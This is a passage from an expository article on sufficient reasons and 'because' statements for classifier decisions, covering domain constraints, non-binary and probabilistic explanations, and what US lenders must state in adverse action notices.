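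When a decision is made by a narrow margin, fewer of the characteristics behind it have substitutes. In the nine-member committee from earlier, only a five-to-four vote has a single sufficient reason. If the members vote at random, this happens about half the time (252 of the 512 possible votes). C1 is similar, because each additional alternative an admitted applicant has adds another sufficient reason. If trained classifiers follow this pattern, strict "because" statements will be available most often for borderline cases and least often for applicants who qualify in several ways.

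## Does the answer change with how the inputs are described?

The lender that approves everyone over 40, and everyone over 30 with a job, approves the same people whether age is described as one feature or several. But its approval of an employed 45-year-old has one sufficient reason if age is one feature and two if age is several. So whether a decision has a single sufficient reason depends on how its inputs are described, and a strict "because" statement can be true under one description and false under another.

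### Inputs that cannot occur

The definitions so far treat every combination of feature values as a possible input, but some combinations never occur. For example, nobody takes an advanced course without its prerequisite. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) proposes ignoring such inputs. A property then guarantees a decision if every input that can occur with that property gets that decision.

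Existing software can find the sufficient reasons when only some inputs are possible. Let k be a formula that is true of exactly the possible inputs, and let f be the decision's formula. Gorji and Rubin prove that the sufficient reasons in this case are those of the formula "k implies f", or ¬k ∨ f. This formula is true of an input if the input is impossible or gets the decision, so a property guarantees the formula exactly when it guarantees the decision on all possible inputs.

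Suppose an employer's classifier accepts everyone who has a bachelor's degree (B) and ignores postgraduate degrees (P), so f = B. Nobody has a postgraduate degree without a bachelor's degree, so k is "P implies B". Then

k implies f = (P ∧ ¬B) ∨ B = B ∨ P

If we ignore the constraint that everyone with a postgraduate degree (P) also has a bachelor's degree (B), the acceptance of a woman with both degrees has one sufficient reason, {B}. With the constraint it has two, {B} and {P}, because a postgraduate degree then guarantees a bachelor's degree and therefore acceptance. So "The classifier accepted her because she has a bachelor's degree" is true without the constraint and false with it. Changing one feature at a time gives the same result. Removing only her bachelor's degree produces an impossible person, whom the formula with the constraint counts as accepted, so B is no longer necessary.

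A constraint can also reduce the number of reasons. Suppose a Canadian employer accepts applicants who have a driving licence (A) and speak English (B), and those who have a driving licence and speak French (C):

f = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C)

An applicant with a licence who speaks both languages has two sufficient reasons, {A, B} and {A, C}. If every applicant speaks at least one of the languages, k is B ∨ C, and

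k implies f = (¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ A

Now the only sufficient reason is {A}, so the employer accepted the applicant because of the licence. Most people would say the same, since the language requirement excludes nobody.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every sufficient reason we find without the constraint contains one that we find with it. This is because a property that guarantees the decision on all inputs also guarantees it on the possible ones, and dropping whatever is no longer needed leaves a sufficient reason. A constraint can therefore make the shortest reason shorter but never longer. Counting impossible inputs as rejected instead of ignoring them would be a mistake, because a reason for acceptance would then also have to guarantee that the input is possible, which can make it much longer.

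Some of the new reasons look odd. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognize noughts-and-crosses boards on which X has won, and added the rules of the game as a constraint. For one board, a sufficient reason is that three particular squares are empty and the bottom right corner has an O, with no mention of any X. The inference is sound for real boards because, with those squares empty, O cannot have completed a line and the game cannot be a draw, so X must have won.

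### Comparing what the reasons cover

The reason {P} is odd in the same way, since the employer's classifier does not use postgraduate degrees. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such a reason superfluous and propose a way to remove it. The *coverage* of a property is the set of possible inputs that have it. They discard a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. {B} covers everyone with a bachelor's degree, while {P} covers only those who also have a postgraduate degree, so they keep {B} and discard {P}, which makes the "because" statement about the bachelor's degree true again.

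Cooper and Amgoud show that the number of superfluous reasons can grow exponentially if we don't compare which inputs each reason covers. In their example, a classifier looks only at its last feature, which is constrained to be true exactly when about half or more of the others are. With 21 features, all true, suppose the last is true exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. Any 10 of those 20 guarantee the decision, so there are 184,756 sufficient reasons besides the last feature itself. Each covers only some of the inputs for which the last feature is true, so comparing coverage leaves the last feature as the only reason.

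Ignoring the constraint entirely would also have left one reason in this example, but it is not a safe shortcut. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, describe an adoption agency that uses three features: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent (S1), whether the child is of the same race as the second (S2), and whether the parents are of the same race as each other (S). Its rule is

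(S1 ∧ S2) ∨ (¬S1 ∧ ¬S2 ∧ S)

Suppose all three features are true. If we ignore how the features constrain each other, the only sufficient reason for approval is {S1, S2}, so the agency seems to have approved the couple because both parents match the child. But any two of the features imply the third, and among the families that are possible under this constraint, the rule approves exactly those in which the parents are of the same race (S). {S} is therefore also a sufficient reason, and it covers more families than {S1, S2}, so the agency approved this couple because they are not mixed-race. If S is a protected feature, ignoring the constraint makes a biased decision look unbiased.

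The table compares the three methods. Its last row covers a classifier that uses feature X, where a second feature, Y, always has the same value as X.

| Decision | Constraint ignored | Impossible inputs excluded | Coverage compared as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both degrees | {B} | {B}, {P} | {B} |
| Licence and both languages | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A} | {A} |
| Adoption | {S1, S2} | {S1, S2}, {S} | {S} |
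| X and Y always equal | {X} | {X}, {Y} | {X}, {Y} |

Coverage does not distinguish X from Y because {X} and {Y} cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud also define a *preferred* explanation, which keeps one reason from each group of reasons that cover the same inputs. This makes the reason unique, but only because a program picked one arbitrarily. It seems better to call X and Y two names for one fact.

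Before Cooper and Amgoud proposed comparing coverage, Gorji and Rubin (2021) had considered it in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*. They decided not to require it, because the reason that covers more can be longer. Their later paper has an example from a decision tree that predicts recovery after a head injury. The data put patients into seven age bands, and the tree's description has a separate yes-or-no feature for each band. One patient in the first band has two sufficient reasons. Both include the same two clinical findings, but one adds that the patient is in the first band, and the other adds that the patient is in neither the sixth nor the seventh. The second reason is one characteristic longer but applies to patients in five bands instead of one, and Gorji and Rubin report both.

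Comparing coverage also takes more computation. To check that a property guarantees a decision, a solver searches for one counterexample. To check that no other reason covers more, it must consider every rival property and find, for each, an input that rules it out. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than coNP. Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most n such checks, where n is the number of features.

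Checking only a sample of inputs, such as a dataset, reduces the time to polynomial, but the explanations may then be false outside the sample. Cooper and Amgoud illustrate this with a classifier that recognizes mammals. If the sample contains mice and eagles but no platypus, "it feeds its young with milk" can explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the explanations cannot both be right.

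All of this assumes that the constraint is true of everyone. Ignatiev and colleagues mention methods that extract constraints from data, but a pattern in a dataset may have exceptions elsewhere. The earlier German loan data, for example, contained no single women borrowing for a car. A "because" statement that relies on such a constraint may be wrong if the constraint has exceptions.

### Features with more than two values

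In the head injury example, the two reasons disappear if age is one feature with seven values. The only sufficient reason is then that the patient is in the first age band and has the two clinical findings. But this reason doesn't show that the prediction would have been the same in each of the first five bands.

This is a general problem with features that have more than two values, since a true "because" statement then guarantees only that *some* change to each named characteristic reverses the decision.

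Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, discuss a classifier that predicts whether a patient is susceptible to a disease from age, blood type and weight. It answers yes for a patient who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. There are two sufficient reasons, {55 or over, type A} and {55 or over, overweight}, so no "because" statement is true. Blood type and weight together form a contrastive explanation, and there are six ways to change both. Their results imply that only three of the six reverse the decision:

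| New blood type | Normal weight | Underweight |
|---|---|---|
| B | yes | yes |
| AB | no | yes |
| O | no | no |

The decision is always yes for patients aged 55 or over with type A or type B. Ji and Darwiche therefore replace {55 or over, type A} with {55 or over, type A or B}, which they call a *general sufficient reason*. For each feature it mentions, a general sufficient reason gives a set of values that includes the instance's own. Together, these sets must guarantee the decision, and adding any value to any set must break that guarantee. There must also be no way to guarantee the decision using such sets for only some of those features.

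Two classifiers can have the same sufficient reasons for a decision but different general sufficient reasons. Ji and Darwiche describe a second classifier that gives this patient the same answer for the same two sufficient reasons, but its general sufficient reasons are {55 or over, type A or O} and {55 or over, overweight or normal weight}. Zhang and Darwiche give another medical example, where one sufficient reason for a diagnosis is high blood pressure with a normal heart rate. The general version is high *or low* blood pressure with a normal or high heart rate. A doctor who read only the first version could easily think that low blood pressure was evidence against the diagnosis.

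These explanations can make a "because" statement more informative. Suppose a simpler classifier ignores weight and answers yes exactly when a patient is at least 55 and has type A or B. In the strict sense, it answered yes for our patient because she is at least 55 and has type A. "Because she is at least 55 and has type A or B" is more helpful, since she can learn from it that type B would have made no difference and that type O would have reversed the answer.

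Darwiche notes that we can recover the ordinary sufficient reasons from the general ones by replacing each list with the instance's own value. A decision with only one general sufficient reason therefore has only one ordinary sufficient reason. The converse is false. Ji and Darwiche give an abstract counterexample, which we can turn into a story about a journal. Two referees rate each paper excellent, good or poor, and the journal accepts a paper if one referee rates it excellent and the other rates it at least good. If both rate a paper excellent, the only sufficient reason is that both did. But there are two general sufficient reasons:

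- {first referee: excellent; second referee: excellent or good}
- {first referee: excellent or good; second referee: excellent}

"The journal accepted the paper because both referees rated it excellent" is true under the strict rule. Most readers would take it to mean that the journal needed two excellent ratings, which is false.

A stricter test prevents this by requiring the *general reason* to be a single conjunction. Ji and Darwiche define the general reason in the same way as the complete reason, except that its parts can be any facts about single features that follow from the instance, such as "type A or B". It is the weakest such condition that guarantees the decision. If it is a single conjunction, any change that takes only one feature outside its listed values reverses the decision. If such a change left the decision the same, then "the feature has its old value or this new one",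 together with the rest of the instance, would guarantee the decision. This condition follows from the instance, so the general reason, as the weakest, would have to be true of the changed input, but the changed input violates the conjunction. The journal's decision fails the test because an "or" joins parts of its general reason. When all features are two-valued, the general reason is the same as the complete reason, so the test is the same as the strict rule.

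### Thresholds, merged features and split features

If we treated every age as a separate value instead of grouping ages into intervals, the lender's only sufficient reason for approving the employed 45-year-old would be that the applicant is exactly 45. The general sufficient reason would instead be that the applicant is over 40.

Even then, the lender would have approved the same applicant at 35, because the applicant has a job. "Over 30 and employed" also guarantees approval. It is not a general sufficient reason, because it includes employment when age alone can guarantee the decision. But it is part of the general reason, which is "over 40, or over 30 and employed". So the strict "because" statement about being over 40 is true when age is a single feature, but the stricter test rejects it. This is a good argument for using the stricter test for numeric features, since a reader would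 naturally infer from the "because" statement that a slightly younger applicant would have been refused.

Merging features can also reduce several sufficient reasons to one. Greg's admission by C1 has two sufficient reasons because he has both applied before and gained work experience. Suppose the university's form asks only whether an applicant has "previous experience", meaning either of these, and H stands for a yes. The classifier becomes E ∧ (H ∨ G), and Greg's only sufficient reason is {E, H}. Similarly, if three examiners all vote to pass a thesis that needs two votes, and the input records only the number of yes votes, the only sufficient reason is that there were three, or, in the general version, that there were at least two.

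If we can define features freely, we can do this for any decision. We could define a new feature that is true exactly when an applicant satisfies the complete reason, and describe everyone by that feature alone. A "because" statement about that feature would always be true, but the feature's definition would still contain the "or". This suggests that writers should fix the features before looking at the decision, preferably by using the questions people actually answered.

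The way software encodes those answers can produce misleading reasons even if nobody intends it. Many programs turn a question with several possible answers into a separate yes-or-no feature for each answer. Cooper and Bousdira give the example of a bonus that depends on three features: male (M), female (F) and met goals (G). The trained rule is (M ∧ G) ∨ (F ∧ G). For a man who met his goals, the only sufficient reason is {M, G}, which gives the false impression that he would not have got the bonus as a woman. In their simplified example, everyone is either male or female and not both. With this constraint, the only sufficient reason is {G}, so the encoding alone had put his sex into the "because" statement.

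### Guarantees that hold most of the time

Sufficient reasons can be long because they allow no exceptions, so several researchers have relaxed the requirement. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) defines a *δ-sufficient reason* as a property of the instance such that an input chosen uniformly at random from those with that property gets the same decision with probability at least δ. As before, we look for properties with no smaller part that also qualifies. If δ is 1, these are the ordinary sufficient reasons. If δ is 0.95, up to 5% of the inputs with the property can get the other decision.

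The number of reasons depends on δ. C1 admits seven of the eight possible applicants who passed the entrance exam, or 87.5%, so passing alone is enough when δ = 0.85. No set of properties without E is enough, because C1 rejects everyone who failed, so {E} is the only 0.85-sufficient reason for Greg's admission. When δ = 0.95, he again has two reasons, {E, ¬F} and {E, W}. If the bracket in C1 contained five alternatives instead of three, C1 would admit 31 of every 32 applicants who passed, and {E} would be enough at δ = 0.95 as well.

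The number of reasons can also go up. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a decision tree with three features, where the only sufficient reason for one decision includes all three. If a reason only has to keep the decision the same for at least 70% of inputs (δ = 0.7), there are two reasons. Fixing the first two features keeps the decision the same for 75% of inputs, and fixing the third alone does so for 70%.

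Relaxing the requirement can shorten explanations considerably. For neural networks with two-valued neurons, Izza and colleagues report that it cuts their length by between one third and two thirds. But several of the guarantees behind a "because" statement no longer hold:

- **The same property can lead to the other decision.** The applicant who passed the exam but has no earlier application, high grades or work experience also has {E}, and C1 rejects her.
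- **The reason can omit something necessary.** For Susan, too, {E} is the only reason at δ = 0.85, but C1 would have rejected her if she had had low grades.
- **Reasons for opposite decisions can apply to one person.** The rejected applicant has {E}, which is a reason for Susan's admission, as well as {F, ¬G, ¬W}, which guarantees her own rejection.
- **Adding a characteristic can weaken a reason.** C1 admits 87.5% of the applicants who passed the exam, but only 75% of those who passed and have low grades.

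Probabilistic reasons are also harder to find because a longer property can be weaker. Arenas and colleagues show that removing characteristics one at a time, which always finds an ordinary sufficient reason, can fail when δ is below 1. In an example with three features and δ = 5/8, the whole instance qualifies, removing any one characteristic makes it fail, and removing all three makes it qualify again. They prove that, unless P = NP, no method can find a minimal δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time, even for decision trees. Removing characteristics one at a time still often works in practice. Izza and colleagues cite experiments with decision trees in which 99.8% of the explanations found this way were minimal.

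The probabilities also depend on which inputs we count. Arenas and colleagues count all combinations equally, but applicants who pass the exam probably tend to have high grades too, so C1 could admit well over 87.5% of real applicants with {E}. A writer who relies on such a reason should therefore give both the percentage and the group it refers to, as in "C1 admits 87.5% of possible applicants who passed the exam", which is true and easy to check. Writing "C1 admitted Greg because he passed the exam" would wrongly imply that passing guarantees admission.

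## What can a writer say when there are several sufficient reasons?

If a decision has several sufficient reasons, no strict "because" statement about it is true, but a writer can still make many other true statements about it. The table gives six forms such statements can take, the condition that makes each one true, and an example about Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before, has low grades and has work experience.

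| Form | True exactly when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "One reason is ..." | the named property is a sufficient reason | One reason C1 admitted Greg is that he passed the exam and has work experience. |
| "It was enough that ..." | the named property guarantees the decision | It was enough that he passed the exam and had applied before. |
| "... would not have ... without ..." | the named characteristic is necessary | C1 would not have admitted him without a pass in the exam. |
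| "... because ... and either ... or ..." (the looser use) | the named condition is the complete reason | C1 admitted him because he passed the exam and had either applied before or gained work experience. |
| "To change the decision, both ... and ... would have to change" | the named characteristics form a contrastive explanation, and everything else stays the same | To change the decision without changing his exam result, both his earlier application and his work experience would have to change. |
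| "... even if ..., because ..." | after the stated change, a property that the instance already has is the only sufficient reason | C1 would have admitted him even if this had been his first application, because he passed the exam and has work experience. |

The first two forms differ in whether a writer can include unnecessary facts. "It was enough that Greg passed the exam, had applied before and has work experience" is true, even though he could have done without either of the last two. A writer can't include such unnecessary facts after "One reason is".

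The fifth form would be false without its proviso about the exam, because failing the exam would have been enough to get Greg rejected. It doesn't need to mention his grades, since better grades could only have helped him.

A writer can avoid both the looser "because" and the ambiguous "or" by stating Greg's complete reason in two sentences: "Greg needed to pass the exam. Once he had passed, his earlier application and his work experience were each enough to get him in."

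### What "without" covers

C1 admits nobody who fails the exam, so "C1 would not have admitted Greg without a pass in the exam" would still be true if Greg's name were replaced with that of any other admitted applicant. "C1 would not have admitted Susan without high grades" does not apply to every admitted applicant, since Greg got in with low grades. A reader could easily mistake the sentence about Susan for a general rule.

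Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define a general and an individual version of the statement "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different". In the general version, every input that lacks *any* part of E must get a different decision. In the individual version, E is part of the instance, and the decision must be different whenever *all* of E changes and nothing else does. English has the same ambiguity. "C1 would have rejected Greg if he had not applied before and gained work experience" is true if it means he had done neither, but false if it means he had not done both. "Neither ... nor" makes the first meaning clear.

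If features have more than two values, there may be no true sentence of this kind. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach if the weather is hot. It chooses the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it chooses the cinema. On a hot day, it chooses the beach, and it would have chosen something else if the day had not been hot. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. "If it had not been freezing, the choice would have been different" is false, because the classifier would still have chosen the cinema on a mild day. "If the friend had not liked reading, the choice would have been different" is also false, because the classifier would still have chosen the cinema for a friend who likes climbing. Even changing both features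 does not guarantee a different choice. The writer has to name the new value instead: "If it had been hot, the classifier would have chosen the beach."

### "Even if ... because"

The last form in the table lets a writer use "because" in the strict sense even though the original decision has several sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate it with a second admissions classifier, which also takes into account whether an applicant comes from a rich hometown (R):

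C2 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W ∨ R)

Susan passed the exam, is a first-time applicant, has high grades, has no work experience and comes from a rich hometown. C2 admits her for two sufficient reasons, {E, G} and {E, R}, so no plain "because" statement is true. With low grades, only {E, R} would have remained. C2 would therefore have admitted her even if her grades had been low, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

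To state the definition, let α be the original instance, ρ the property of α that we change, and β the instance after we have changed every characteristic in ρ. The decision on α stays the same "even if" we change ρ, "because τ", if two conditions hold:

- τ is a property of α.
- τ is the complete reason for the decision on β.

The definition implies that the classifier makes the same decision on α and β, though it does not state this explicitly. Since τ is a single property and the complete reason for the decision on β, it is a sufficient reason for that decision. Every input with τ therefore gets the same decision as β, including the original instance α. τ and ρ also have no characteristic in common, because β has every characteristic in τ and none in ρ.

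The first condition is essential. In the earlier example (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z), changing both X and Y in the input X, Y, Z leaves the answer at yes, but the reason for that answer is now {¬X, ¬Y, Z}, which the original input does not have. The classifier would still have answered yes if X and Y had both been false, but we can't add a "because" that also applies to the original input.

If we change nothing, β is the same as α, and the definition becomes that of a plain "because" statement. When there are several sufficient reasons, the "even if" clause can remove all but one of them. To do this, the change must affect at least one characteristic in each of the other reasons, leave τ alone, and create no new reasons.

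An "even if" clause may have to change more than one property. Suppose Greg also had high grades, so that C1's decision to admit him had three sufficient reasons, {E, ¬F}, {E, G} and {E, W}. If we change only his grades, two reasons remain, and we still can't use "because". If we also make him a first-time applicant, only {E, W} remains. We can then say that C1 would have admitted him even if he had been a first-time applicant with low grades, because he passed the exam and has work experience. The clause can become long when many properties have to change. If all nine members of a committee vote yes and five votes are enough, the clause has to change four votes before the other five become the only sufficient reason.

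### April and Robin

Darwiche and Hirth's case study uses a more complicated admissions classifier. It admits applicants who passed the exam if they are applying for the first time and have high grades or work experience, or if they have applied before and come from a rich hometown. It also admits anyone who has high grades, work experience and a rich hometown, even if they failed the exam:

[E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

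April passed the exam (E), is a first-time applicant (F), has high grades (G) and work experience (W), and does not come from a rich hometown. Her admission has two sufficient reasons, {E, F, G} and {E, F, W}. The classifier would have admitted her even without work experience, because she passed the exam, is a first-time applicant and has high grades. It would have rejected her if any one of these three had also been different. Since she does have work experience, she needs only the first two, because work experience can replace high grades.

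Both of April's reasons can follow "even if ... because", but some sufficient reasons cannot. Another applicant, Robin, has all five features, and the decision to admit Robin has five sufficient reasons, including {E, G, R}. If an applicant with these three characteristics is applying for the first time, {E, F, G} is also a sufficient reason, and if they have applied before, {E, ¬F, R} is. So no change to Robin's application can leave {E, G, R} as the only sufficient reason. The same is true of {E, R, W}.

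This problem does not arise with C1, C2 or any other classifier in which each feature can count in only one direction. Suppose such a classifier admits someone and τ is one of the sufficient reasons. If we change every favourable characteristic outside τ to its opposite, only those in τ are left. A sufficient reason for admission by such a classifier contains only favourable characteristics, so any sufficient reason that remains must be contained in τ. No sufficient reason is a proper part of another, so τ is the only one left.

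An "even if" statement does not show whether the original decision had one sufficient reason or several. C1 would have rejected Jackie even if she had had high grades, because she failed the exam, and that was the only reason for the original decision. C2 would have admitted Susan even if she had not had high grades, but her high grades gave C2 a second reason to admit her. For Susan, the writer can add that C2 would also have admitted her even if she had not come from a rich hometown, because she passed the exam and has high grades. Together, the two statements about Susan give both of her reasons and show that she didn't need both her grades and her hometown.

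### Shortening a long list

A writer can describe two sufficient reasons in full, but not millions. Audemard and colleagues describe a decision tree whose classification of one image of a handwritten digit has 19,115,685 sufficient reasons. Ninety-four of the image's characteristics are relevant, and six of those are necessary. A writer can summarize such a decision in several ways, but each leaves something out.

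A writer can list only the **necessary characteristics**. For the digit, this gives a short and accurate list of six pixels. Changing any one of them would have changed the classification. But the six pixels together do not guarantee that classification, since the decision has more than one sufficient reason. The list also leaves out the 88 other pixels that belong to some sufficient reason. For other decisions the list is empty, as when three examiners all vote to pass a thesis that needs two votes.

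A writer can give **the shortest reason**, which guarantees the decision but hides the alternatives. There may also be several shortest reasons. Greg's two reasons, for example, are equally short, with two characteristics each. For the trees that distinguish the digits 3 and 8, the median number of shortest reasons per decision was 32. For some decisions about the digits 4 and 9, the program stopped after listing 10,000.

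Looking for the shortest reason may also save little space. Audemard and colleagues compared the shortest reasons with those found by the usual method of removing characteristics one at a time. The median length was the same in 11 of the 12 datasets they report, and fell from 14 characteristics to 13 in the other.

The shortest reason can also differ from the one a person would find by following the classifier's steps. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) describes a simple machine that reads a word one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it. The machine accepts the word "bbbbb". Someone following its steps would see that it reaches an accepting state after the first two letters, and could give those letters as the reason. A shorter reason is the "b" in the third position, which is enough by itself for the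 machine to accept any five-letter word. A reader who knew only the shorter reason might expect a different third letter to change the result, but the first two letters would still be enough.

A writer can choose the sufficient reason whose facts the reader understands or cares about. Greg, for example, may be more interested in the one that includes his work experience. This can make an explanation more useful, but the reader needs to know that the writer chose it from several. Otherwise an institution could always report the reason that makes it look best.

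People may also prefer an explanation that is not a sufficient reason. Amgoud and Cooper cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne's argument that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how they could get a better outcome. For a rejected applicant, that would be a contrastive explanation. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that statements of the form "if it were not the case that E" seem to suit people better than lists of alternative values, because there are fewer of them and they are shorter. They base this on the formal properties of the explanations, not on a test of how well readers understand them.

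**A score for each characteristic.** The *explanatory importance* of a characteristic is the share of the sufficient reasons that contain it:

importance = (number of sufficient reasons that contain the characteristic) ÷ (number of all sufficient reasons)

Greg's exam result has an importance of 1, his earlier application and his work experience 1/2 each, and his low grades 0. Cuartas Granada and colleagues define *formal feature attribution* in the same way and call it an unbiased measure of each feature's influence. The score takes every reason into account, but a program can sometimes compute it without listing them. Audemard and colleagues report a median time of at most one second for 87 of 90 datasets. They show the scores for the digit as a heat map, with stronger colours for pixels that occur in more of the reasons.

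A score of 1 means a characteristic is necessary, and a score of 0 means it is irrelevant. Scores in between are harder to interpret because they do not show which characteristics belong to the same sufficient reason. In the earlier orchid example, the sufficient reasons are {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}, so x1 (fragrant flowers), x2 (one or two leaves) and x3 (large flowers) all score 1/2. Although these scores are equal, a plant lacking both x2 and x3 would still have been classified as a Cattleya, while one lacking both x1 and x2 would not.

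The scores also depend on how many sufficient reasons there are. Suppose the university's form had separate questions about paid and voluntary work, Greg had done both, and either was enough for applicants who had passed the exam. There would then be three sufficient reasons instead of two, and the importance of his earlier application would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although it would be just as useful to him as before. The degree of responsibility, which measures how many other features must change along with this one, would also be 1/3 here, but the two scores can differ. If three examiners all vote to pass a thesis that needs two votes, each vote occurs in two of the three sufficient reasons, so its importance is 2/3, while its responsibility is 1/2.

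For the digit, the most informative short description probably combines several of these summaries: "The classification has 19,115,685 sufficient reasons. Six pixels occur in all of them, and another 88 occur in some." A writer can then add one sufficient reason as an example.

### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

A summary can have practical consequences when it tells someone why a lender refused them credit. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Its examples of reasons are a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too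 much existing debt.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains the current requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. After receiving a complete application, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. The main rules about the reasons are:

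- The lender must disclose the principal reasons. There is no fixed number, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If the lender uses a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what that factor has to do with creditworthiness.
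- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The regulation also rules out some vague answers. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that saying the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

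The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The 2022 circular dealt with complex algorithms. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB had said that lenders using AI or complex credit models could not rely on its sample checklist if the reasons on it did not specifically and accurately describe the principal reasons for a refusal. The commentary still requires accurate reasons. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons in these notices.

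The commentary takes account of the steps a lender follows, which no rule based only on a classifier's formula can do. If a lender scores an application and then has a person review it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If a single factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. The Old Boys' Club Bank never checked Alice's credit, so it could not truthfully cite her bad credit as a reason for refusing her, even though the formula makes it a sufficient reason.

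### A true list that misleads

The commentary does not require the lender to explain how the reasons combine. Suppose three lenders each give an applicant 30 points for long residence in the area, 30 for a long time in the same job and 30 for low debts, and differ only in their pass marks. Maya has recently moved, has just changed jobs and has high debts, so she scores 0 and all three refuse her.

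| Pass mark | Sufficient reasons for the refusal | Changes that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | one, containing all three problems | any one of the three |
| 60 | three, each containing two problems | any two of the three |
| 90 | three, each containing one problem | all three |

Each lender could send Maya the same notice, listing "length of residence, length of employment, level of debt". Every item is true, since each occurs in at least one sufficient reason. But if she pays off her debts and changes nothing else, only the first lender will approve her, and she can't work this out from the notice.

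The commentary's suggested method for choosing reasons does not solve the problem. A lender can compare the applicant's score for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. If applicants who just pass are equally likely to have each of the three advantages, the averages are 10 points per factor at the first lender, 20 at the second and 30 at the third. At each lender, Maya falls equally far short on all three factors, so the method gives the same list of reasons at all three lenders.

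The strict rule does distinguish the first lender from the other two. The first lender refused Maya because she has recently moved, has just changed jobs and has high debts. No strict "because" statement is true of the other two refusals.

The items on a list can also play different roles in the same decision. Darwiche and Ji describe a rejected college applicant who scored below 1450 on the SAT, has medium grades, and failed both the essay and the interview. There are two sufficient reasons for the rejection:

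- an SAT score below 1450, medium grades and a failed interview
- a failed essay and a failed interview

A notice listing all four facts would be accurate, but it would not show that passing the interview was the only single change that would have got the applicant in. Without that, the applicant would have had to pass the essay and also either score at least 1450 on the SAT or have high grades. Someone who responded to the list by retaking the SAT and improving their grades, but failed the essay and interview again, would still be rejected.

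A short addition would make each notice much more useful. The second lender could tell Maya, "We would have approved your application if any two of these three had met our standards." The college could tell its applicant, "Passing the interview would have been enough. Otherwise, you would have needed to pass the essay and have either a higher SAT score or high grades."
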